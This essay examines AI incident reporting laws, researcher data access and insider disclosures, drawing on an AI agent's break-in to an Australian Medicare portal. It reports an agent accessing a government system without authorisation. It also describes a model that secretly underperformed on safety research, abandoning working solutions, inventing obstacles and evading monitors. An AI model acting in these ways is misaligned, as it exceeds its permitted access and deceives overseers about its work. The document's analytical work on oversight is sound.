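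The agency was already repairing the portal on September 14, four days after the email, but the published timeline doesn't give the date it finished, so the correction time is unknown. For the 83 days before the email, the people who ran the portal didn't know about a security hole that an AI agent had found without being specifically told to look for one. Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", so a human attacker might have found the same hole.

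### What would have stayed hidden

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare break-in might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't written to the agency. This is the strongest evidence for self-reporting. The portal's owner had missed the break-in for almost three months, no user had suffered visible harm, no journalist or researcher had any reason to look, and only OpenAI had the records.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems, and OpenAI identified the attacker and supplied much of the explanation. METR then added an independent account of the scale and motives. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified the system's owner, and the public learned of the break-in from the prime minister. The detailed sequence of delays on both sides emerged only because a senator asked for the documents.

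OpenAI's August 26 post about Hugging Face doesn't mention the Medicare portal, although the company had recorded that break-in two weeks earlier. OpenAI had a good reason not to name the portal publicly, since the vulnerability might still have been open, but that didn't justify leaving the portal's owner uninformed for another 15 days.

OpenAI may have moved quickly over Hugging Face because the attack was already public, and slowly over Medicare because nobody else knew. The dates fit this explanation, but two cases can't establish it. The Hugging Face attack was also far more serious, and OpenAI discovered it while agents were still active on its own network. The Medicare case was one of many old incidents found in a review that, by early October, covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day.

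Few organizations could repeat such a review, even with full access to the data. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none. The members of parliament had little choice but to take its word.

OpenAI also published damaging evidence that apparently no outsider was about to reveal. On November 4, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when the work was presented as research into making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

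OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the behavior, and its researchers hadn't found the exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI noted that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

This disclosure was much easier to make than the one to Australia because OpenAI had no victim to notify, no unpatched website to protect and no foreign government to coordinate with. The main evidence was a pair of percentages, which carried little privacy or misuse risk. Publishing also warned the people who most needed to know, since researchers at other organizations may use the same model for safety work and could easily mistake deliberately poor results for genuine failure. Without OpenAI's matched tests, an outsider who had noticed a few bad results could hardly have shown that they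 formed a pattern.

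## What must companies report to regulators, and who gets to see it?

Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report break-ins by their agents, so OpenAI decided for itself when to tell the government about the Medicare portal break-in. The European Union and California have reporting laws for AI, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. But none would clearly have covered this break-in, and the reports go to officials, who mostly don't have to tell the victim or the public.

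### Europe's two duties for AI

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and another for the largest general-purpose models.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A supplier could therefore have to report that its hiring tool illegally rejected everyone over 50, even though the tool injured nobody. The supplier must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died, or two if the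 incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It can file an incomplete report first and add to it later.

It is unclear whether this duty applies yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The postponement does not cover Article 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying since August 2, 2026 to AI in some regulated products.

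However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. The amended Act also exempts systems that were on sale before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a hiring tool today can therefore argue that it has no duty to report until at least December 2027. A court might disagree, but for now Article 73 probably applies to very few systems.

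The 2026 regulation also changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office must then promptly inform the national authority.

The duty for the largest models matters more at present. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.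 Developers who haven't signed have the same legal duty but can meet it in another way.

The AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under any reporting duty, the company is the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, and these powers partly make up for that weakness.

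### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The threshold is high. A developer must report losing control of a model, or someone stealing or tampering with its weights, only if this kills or injures someone. It must also report harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For comparison, the WannaCry cyberattack cost England's health service roughly an eighth of that sum. Even if nobody is harmed, a developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception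 during a test designed to provoke it is exempt.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

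The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. The legislature reasoned that publication could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while the danger lasts, but a weak reason to withhold all of it permanently. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is also unclear what a report will lead to.

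Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so an outsider with good evidence has no assurance that anyone will read it. SB 53 separately protects some employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This improves on California's wording because a company can't delay its report simply to gather more facts, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

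A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, but the new office may consider rules that require companies to publish more.

Congress had passed no federal equivalent by early December 2026, although bills to regulate frontier AI were pending. If a federal reporting rule is adopted, both states can let a developer follow it instead of the state rule, provided it is at least as strict. Only New York would still require a copy of each report.

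### When attackers exploit an ordinary product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, whether or not they contain AI. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

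Unlike the AI laws, it also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it. The response team can inform the wider public if needed to limit the damage.

| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who receives it | Maximum fine | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority or AI Office | National law decides; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if the AI Office is in charge | Nothing by default |
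| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious incident involving one of the largest models | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Nothing by default |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Anonymized totals from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in danger | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Anonymized totals from 2028 |
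| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a product | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Affected users are told; sometimes everyone |

### Would a break-in during testing count?

OpenAI's account of the Medicare portal incident is roughly that an agent in an internal test broke into the website and took no personal data.

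Article 73 wouldn't apply, because an agent in an internal test is not a high-risk system on the European market. California and New York would not require a report either, because the break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the agent attacked a third party instead of deceiving its developer. If the agent had also hidden its actions from the developer's monitors, the rule on deception might apply. The developer could still argue that hiding a visit to a statistics website does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

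The Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty to report on the maker of the vulnerable software, not on the agent's developer. A website that an agency builds for its own use is not a product on the EU market. Even if the agent had broken into a commercial product, the manufacturer would have to report the flaw only if it had reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" had exploited it. It is unclear whether an agent looking for medical spending figures counts as a malicious actor.

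That leaves the Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Whether the Medicare break-in was serious enough is debatable, since it apparently did little damage. The AI Act also exempts testing of models that are not yet on the market, so whether the break-in had to be reported may depend on whether the developer had already released the model.

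The attack on Hugging Face is a much better candidate for mandatory reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act made that attack reportable but may not cover future ones. OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) points to agent misbehavior that fell short of the Act's definition of a serious incident. When specialists can't agree after the event, a company's lawyers are unlikely to settle the question in five days, and a cautious company will file anyway.

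A strict reporting deadline would have helped only partly in the Medicare case. OpenAI had a record of the break-in by August 12, so a five-day limit would have required a report by August 17, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in. The report would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, while the people who could repair the portal were in Australia. A reporting duty gets an affected system fixed sooner only if someone also tells its owner, and the AI laws don't require the developer to do that.

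### Australia's plan

On November 10, 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review also recommended considering protection for people who disclose problems.

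Some headlines went further than the recommendation, including Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government does intend to create a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties". But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. In December 2026, AI developers in Australia still had no new duties.

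The proposed wording would clearly cover the Medicare break-in, but "misaligned behaviour" is too broad. Every large model sometimes ignores an instruction, and a duty to report each case would overwhelm a small regulator, as AI-written bug reports have overwhelmed open-source maintainers. Unauthorized access to someone else's computer would be a better trigger for reporting, because a company can usually tell whether it has happened without first judging how dangerous it was.

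The review also proposed options for a "failure to prevent" offense. This kind of offense makes a company liable for not stopping a crime, so prosecutors needn't prove that anyone at the company intended it. It would suit break-ins by agents, which nobody may have intended. But it might also discourage companies from reporting break-ins to the government, since their reports could be used as evidence against them. Australia could reduce this problem by making a prompt report a partial defense.

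A parliamentary committee had already gone further in October, recommending that independent experts be placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert who could see the logs wouldn't have to rely on the company's view of what was serious. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, so the details are probably more contentious than the principle.

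Bot Mutiny reports that the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the 18 measures fit what went wrong.

### What confidential reporting did for aviation

Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach. In the terms used for AI, this was a transferable flaw. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

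The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The next year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and a NASA analyst reads the report and may call with questions. NASA then removes the names. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within 10 days, but not for crimes or accidents.

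The system has received more than two million reports and issued thousands of safety alerts. NASA also publishes many of the reports, without names, in a database that anyone can search, whereas California's law keeps entire reports about companies out of public view. The system's main limitation is that it can't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. A rise in reports about a runway may only mean that pilots have started talking about it. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a problem.

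Removing names from incident reports works in aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so a detailed account of an incident would often identify the developer even without its name. Removing names would work better for individual engineers, who have more to fear from admitting a mistake and whose names readers don't need.

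### What public crash reports revealed

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names.

The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about 10 months involving cars with driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 of them and Honda for 90. This was far more than anyone outside the companies had known about, but the ranking was misleading because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors mostly heard about crashes from customers. Tesla also had many more cars using such a system, and the data didn't include miles driven.

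Public reports of AI incidents would have the same problem. After searching its old records, OpenAI would probably report more break-ins than a competitor that had never looked. Unless the public figures also showed how thoroughly each company monitors its systems, careful companies would look dangerous and have a reason to search less.

The crash reports led NHTSA to open an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in October 2024. The agency had found four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Any one of these crashes might have looked like bad luck, but a regulator with reports from every company in the same format can see a pattern like this much sooner than someone relying on news stories.

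Mandatory reports can still be incomplete. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. Companies could also ask NHTSA to withhold some fields as confidential business information. Tesla routinely did so for its descriptions of crashes, so the public could count the crashes but often couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

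In 2025, NHTSA extended the main reporting deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance. That reduced the companies' paperwork but left the public with fewer crash reports to compare.

Crash reports are safer to publish than many AI reports would be. Nobody can misuse the fact that a car hit a parked truck in fog, but a full report on a jailbreak might contain the prompt. This justifies withholding only the prompt and any user's conversation. A regulator could still publish the company's name, the date, the kind of behavior and whether it has stopped, perhaps after a fixed delay, with little risk of misuse or harm to privacy.

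### What regulators have counted so far

No official counts of AI incident reports have been published yet. California's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York must start producing annual summaries in 2028. Until then, the public mostly learns of a report when the company mentions it or a journalist finds out, as with OpenAI's filing in Europe.

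California's summaries will contain only anonymized, combined figures. The first may well show almost no incidents, but that wouldn't mean that AI systems had behaved well in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face might not appear in the figures because it injured nobody. A case in which someone fell seriously ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice probably wouldn't appear either, unless the developer had also lost control of the model, and the law doesn't define loss of control.

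Another California law, on companion chatbots, will produce figures closer to ordinary users' experience. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will post the data online. Since a referral is the correct response when a user mentions suicide, the figures will show how often the safeguard worked but not how often a chatbot encouraged the user instead.

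## What can outside researchers find, and what limits them?

California's figures won't show how often companion chatbots encourage self-harm, so outside researchers will have to measure it. How much they can measure depends on their access.

The psychologist in the earlier example needed only an ordinary account to estimate the chatbot's failure rate in long conversations, though an invented user may not write like a real one. The number of people harmed also depends on how many such conversations distressed users have, and that number is in the company's logs. A single leaked conversation proves that the failure rate is above zero, but isn't enough to estimate the rate or the number of such conversations.

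Evaluators under contract to a developer can test systems that the public never gets to use. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice. But these evaluators, too, mostly run their own tests and seldom see what ordinary users experience.

| Access | What the researcher sees | What the researcher can establish | What remains unknown |
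|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Answers to the researcher's own prompts | That a harm can happen, and how often in test conversations | How often real users meet it |
| Contract with the developer | Unreleased models, written reasoning, sometimes internal records | What a model can do without its usual safeguards, and sometimes why it misbehaves | Usually, how often real users meet it |
| Donated conversations | Volunteers' complete histories | How harm develops over weeks or months | How typical the volunteers are |
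| Company data on all users | Counts, or a random sample of conversations | How common the harm is | Whether the company left anything out |

OpenAI gave an example of the last kind in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million of its 800 million weekly users. A researcher with a random sample of 10,000 users would expect to find about 15 of them, enough to put the true rate between 0.08% and 0.25%. Checking the estimate therefore wouldn't need an enormous amount of data, but only OpenAI can draw the sample. The figure also describes only the users' distress and doesn't show how well the chatbot replied.

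### What test accounts and donated chats have shown

Outsiders can still find a lot without the company's help. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of 1,200 responses to 60 prompts harmful. That is a serious result for a product teenagers use, but the researchers wrote the prompts to probe for failures, so 53% is not the share of teenagers' conversations that include harmful responses.

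Donated chat logs come closer to real use. ChatGPT users can download their own history and give it to researchers without asking OpenAI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the team defined 28 categories and had a language model do most of the labeling.

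The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs, and the team confirmed 69 messages in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Talk of romance and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The logs don't show whether these topics keep people talking or whether people who talk for longer eventually reach them. Either way, a safety test that stops after a few messages would miss much of the problem.

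All 19 people took part because of the harm, so the study can't show how many users have such experiences. Even a general appeal for volunteers would attract some kinds of users more than others. Volunteers can also consent only for themselves, but their chats may describe other people, such as a former partner or a sick parent.

### How Facebook's researchers lost their access

Studies like these depend on the company tolerating them, as researchers at New York University discovered. In September 2020, their Ad Observatory project began offering Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads volunteers saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why each person had been shown them. The team used the data to find political ads missing from Facebook's public archive.

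That October, Facebook told the team to stop. On August 3, 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts. The extension still worked, but the team lost access to the ad archive and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread. The team had been using CrowdTangle to study misinformation.

Facebook said that Ad Observer collected information about people who hadn't agreed to it, and cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had reason to be nervous, because that settlement cost it $5 billion and followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app. But the people who hadn't agreed to Ad Observer's data collection were advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it respected users'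 privacy. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't prevent good-faith research. Facebook conceded this but left the accounts disabled.

CrowdTangle itself lasted three more years. Facebook had owned it since 2016, so journalists and researchers were using the company's own tool to show which posts did well on its site. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, closed it on August 14, 2024, 12 weeks before the US presidential election. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as how many people viewed a post, but researchers have to apply for access, and most newsrooms don't qualify. Twitter, now X, had ended free access for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

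Even when a company keeps supplying data, the data can be wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. A researcher noticed only because the numbers didn't match another Facebook report. Outside researchers have less access to chatbot use than they had to Facebook activity, because most chatbot conversations are private and no equivalent of CrowdTangle has ever existed for chatbots.

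### Europe's legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to access data without relying on the company's permission. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it in two ways.

The simpler one, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Academics and researchers from nonprofit groups can apply to the company for access. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as illegal content, damage to elections or serious harm to people's physical or mental health.

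Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, and is the provision that could let researchers measure how common a harm is. It has applied since October 29, 2025, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the procedure. Applicants must also belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge, but they need not be based in the EU. They explain what data they need and why, and apply through an online portal to a national regulator, either in their own country or in the one where the company has its EU base.

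The regulator in the company's country makes the decision. This is usually the Irish regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The regulator has 80 working days to refuse the application or send the company a formal request, though it can extend the deadline if it explains why. The company can propose changes, for example if the data don't exist, but it can't refuse simply for commercial reasons. The regulator also chooses the safeguards. For sensitive data, it may require researchers to work inside a secure system and not remove the data from it.

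This procedure is well designed on paper, and it would protect the people in the records much better than a leak. But regulators had received only 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to an official at the time, nobody had yet obtained data. Four months later there was still no approval, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that Bruns (2026) summarizes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

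One apparent exception is probably a misunderstanding. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to investigate Google's AI-written search summaries, but AlgorithmWatch announced only that it was requesting the data.

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). Two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. On February 19, 2026, they received a refusal from the Irish regulator, which found that they had failed five of seven criteria. Although they worked full time at two universities, they hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.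 They now advise involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. By June, Germany's regulator had forwarded three applications to Ireland, of which one had failed and two were pending, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). Another six applicants had withdrawn because the simpler route was enough.

The simpler route produces data, though companies have resisted it. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's acceptance rate rose from 33% to 61%. Applicants to X who told Klinger and colleagues about their experience waited an average of 69 days for a decision. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and prohibited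 researchers from collecting public data themselves (*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Tech Policy Press). X is challenging the fine in court. In a separate case on February 17, 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data before Hungary's elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026).

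### Does Article 40 cover chatbots?

ChatGPT will be the first chatbot to come under Article 40 in its own right. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Article 40 may also cover AI features inside designated services, such as Google's search summaries.

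It is less clear whether researchers could get ordinary ChatGPT conversations. About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT to search the web, but people who confide in it usually aren't searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't decided. If the chat function does count, a university team could ask for a random sample of conversations that mention suicide, read them inside a secure system, and publish how often the replies were dangerous, which nobody outside OpenAI can do now.

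The right under Article 40 won't help with most companion chatbots, because they have far fewer than 45 million European users. It is also slow, since someone who applies in January 2027 could wait until May for a decision before starting the study. A researcher who already has good evidence that a chatbot encourages self-harm should report it at once and use Article 40 to find out how widespread the problem is.

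### What a safe harbor protects

Researchers with ordinary accounts don't need anyone to give them data, but they may have to break the developer's rules. Testing whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm, for example, can look like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked developers for a safe harbor, limited to research that followed the rules for disclosure. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted organizations could vet researchers, or that developers could offer a fair appeal, since a developer can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

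The risk to researchers was real, though it usually fell short of a lawsuit. Midjourney, an image generator, had repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. Lack of protection also keeps information from the public. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, writes that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers.

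Governments have helped a little. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but testing whether an AI gives bad medical advice may not count as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main problem was the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

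The most specific standard came in 2026 from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organizations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over the authorized work. These promises cover much of the 2024 proposal.

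But the standard is voluntary and applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If the companion chatbot company adopted it, the psychologist would be safe from that company, but the larger developer whose model the chatbot runs on could still object to the tests. A private promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, cover an employee who takes internal records, or require the company to share data.

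### The price of an invitation

Contracted evaluators don't have to worry about being banned for doing the work, but they give up some control over what they can say about it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was subject to OpenAI's redactions, and METR had accepted a similar condition a year earlier. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR noted that the other reports on its website at the time had not required such approval.

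Contracts can restrict what researchers disclose about their funding, as well as technical details. Epoch AI, a research group, built a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with OpenAI's money. Its contract prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had done strikingly well on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch later said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Nothing suggests that the scores were false, but readers couldn't take the relationship into account.

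Government institutes have more standing than a small nonprofit, but they have also depended on developers to grant them access. Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said in 2024 that it would publish only some of its test results and would withhold proprietary or security-sensitive information. It is not a regulator, and it relied on developers to provide their models voluntarily. In August 2024, its American counterpart signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Such an institute can warn a developer privately before the public is exposed to a problem, which may be the quickest way to get it corrected. But if the developer ignores the warning and the institute publishes it, the institute may lose access to the next model.

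Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator's report might reveal an unpatched vulnerability, a working jailbreak or a customer's data. Competitors can learn from a model's written reasoning, which is one reason OpenAI gave for hiding it from ordinary users. Evaluators also make mistakes, and a developer can often correct them before publication. A contract could address these concerns without giving the developer a general right to approve the report. It could list the grounds for removing something, give the developer a fixed number of days to object, and let the evaluator state publicly that a removal affected the conclusions. A developer that wanted only to protect secrets would lose little by agreeing to these terms.

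## What have leaks and public statements by insiders achieved?

Employees can talk to a reporter without the company's invitation, and the company has no right to edit what is published. Insiders can also show what a company knew, which test accounts and donated chats can't. Since 2021, their disclosures have pushed technology companies to reverse particular decisions within days. They have done much less to change the law, and it is usually hard to tell how much a leak contributed to a later law or lawsuit.

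### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who had worked on political misinformation, left the company in May 2021 with photographs of thousands of pages of internal research and discussions. Whistleblower Aid, a legal nonprofit, helped her file at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates listed companies. The complaints alleged that Facebook had misled investors by hiding harms that its own researchers had found. Her lawyers also gave documents to Congress, after blacking out personal details such as the names of users and junior employees.

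Haugen at first relied on one newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*, for publicity. It began publishing its findings on September 13, 2021. In October, a group of 17 American news organizations obtained the redacted copies made for Congress and published many more stories. Haugen never posted the raw collection online.

The best-known document was a slide stating that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and on September 29 it published two of the research presentations with its own notes. The objection was correct, but the finding is still not reassuring. Readers of a selective leak often see the most striking line first and may get the context weeks later, from the company with the most reason to play down the finding.

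Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram on September 27, 13 days after the *Journal*'s story about teenage girls. Instagram began offering users reminders to take a break in December, the day before its head testified to the Senate. The company's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, examined a program that had shielded millions of prominent users from normal enforcement. Facebook, by then called Meta, accepted most of the board's recommendations at least in part.

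Haugen had asked Congress for much more, including a specialist regulator and legal liability for how Facebook ranks posts. Congress passed neither in the next three years. The Kids Online Safety Act, which two senators introduced in February 2022 after holding hearings on her evidence, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. No SEC case based on her complaints is publicly known. But state attorneys general opened an investigation in November 2021, and 33 states jointly sued Meta in October 2023.

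Haugen's testimony to the European Parliament can at most have strengthened the EU's Digital Services Act, which people sometimes credit to her too. The European Commission had proposed the law nine months before the first story.

The leak also led Facebook, in October 2021, to close some internal discussions of platform safety to staff who didn't work on the subject. In 2025, four current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had started screening research on sensitive topics after the leak, and had discouraged researchers from recording evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business. If the employees are right, a leak can leave less evidence for both future insiders and the company's own safety staff.

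### Meta's rules for chatbots

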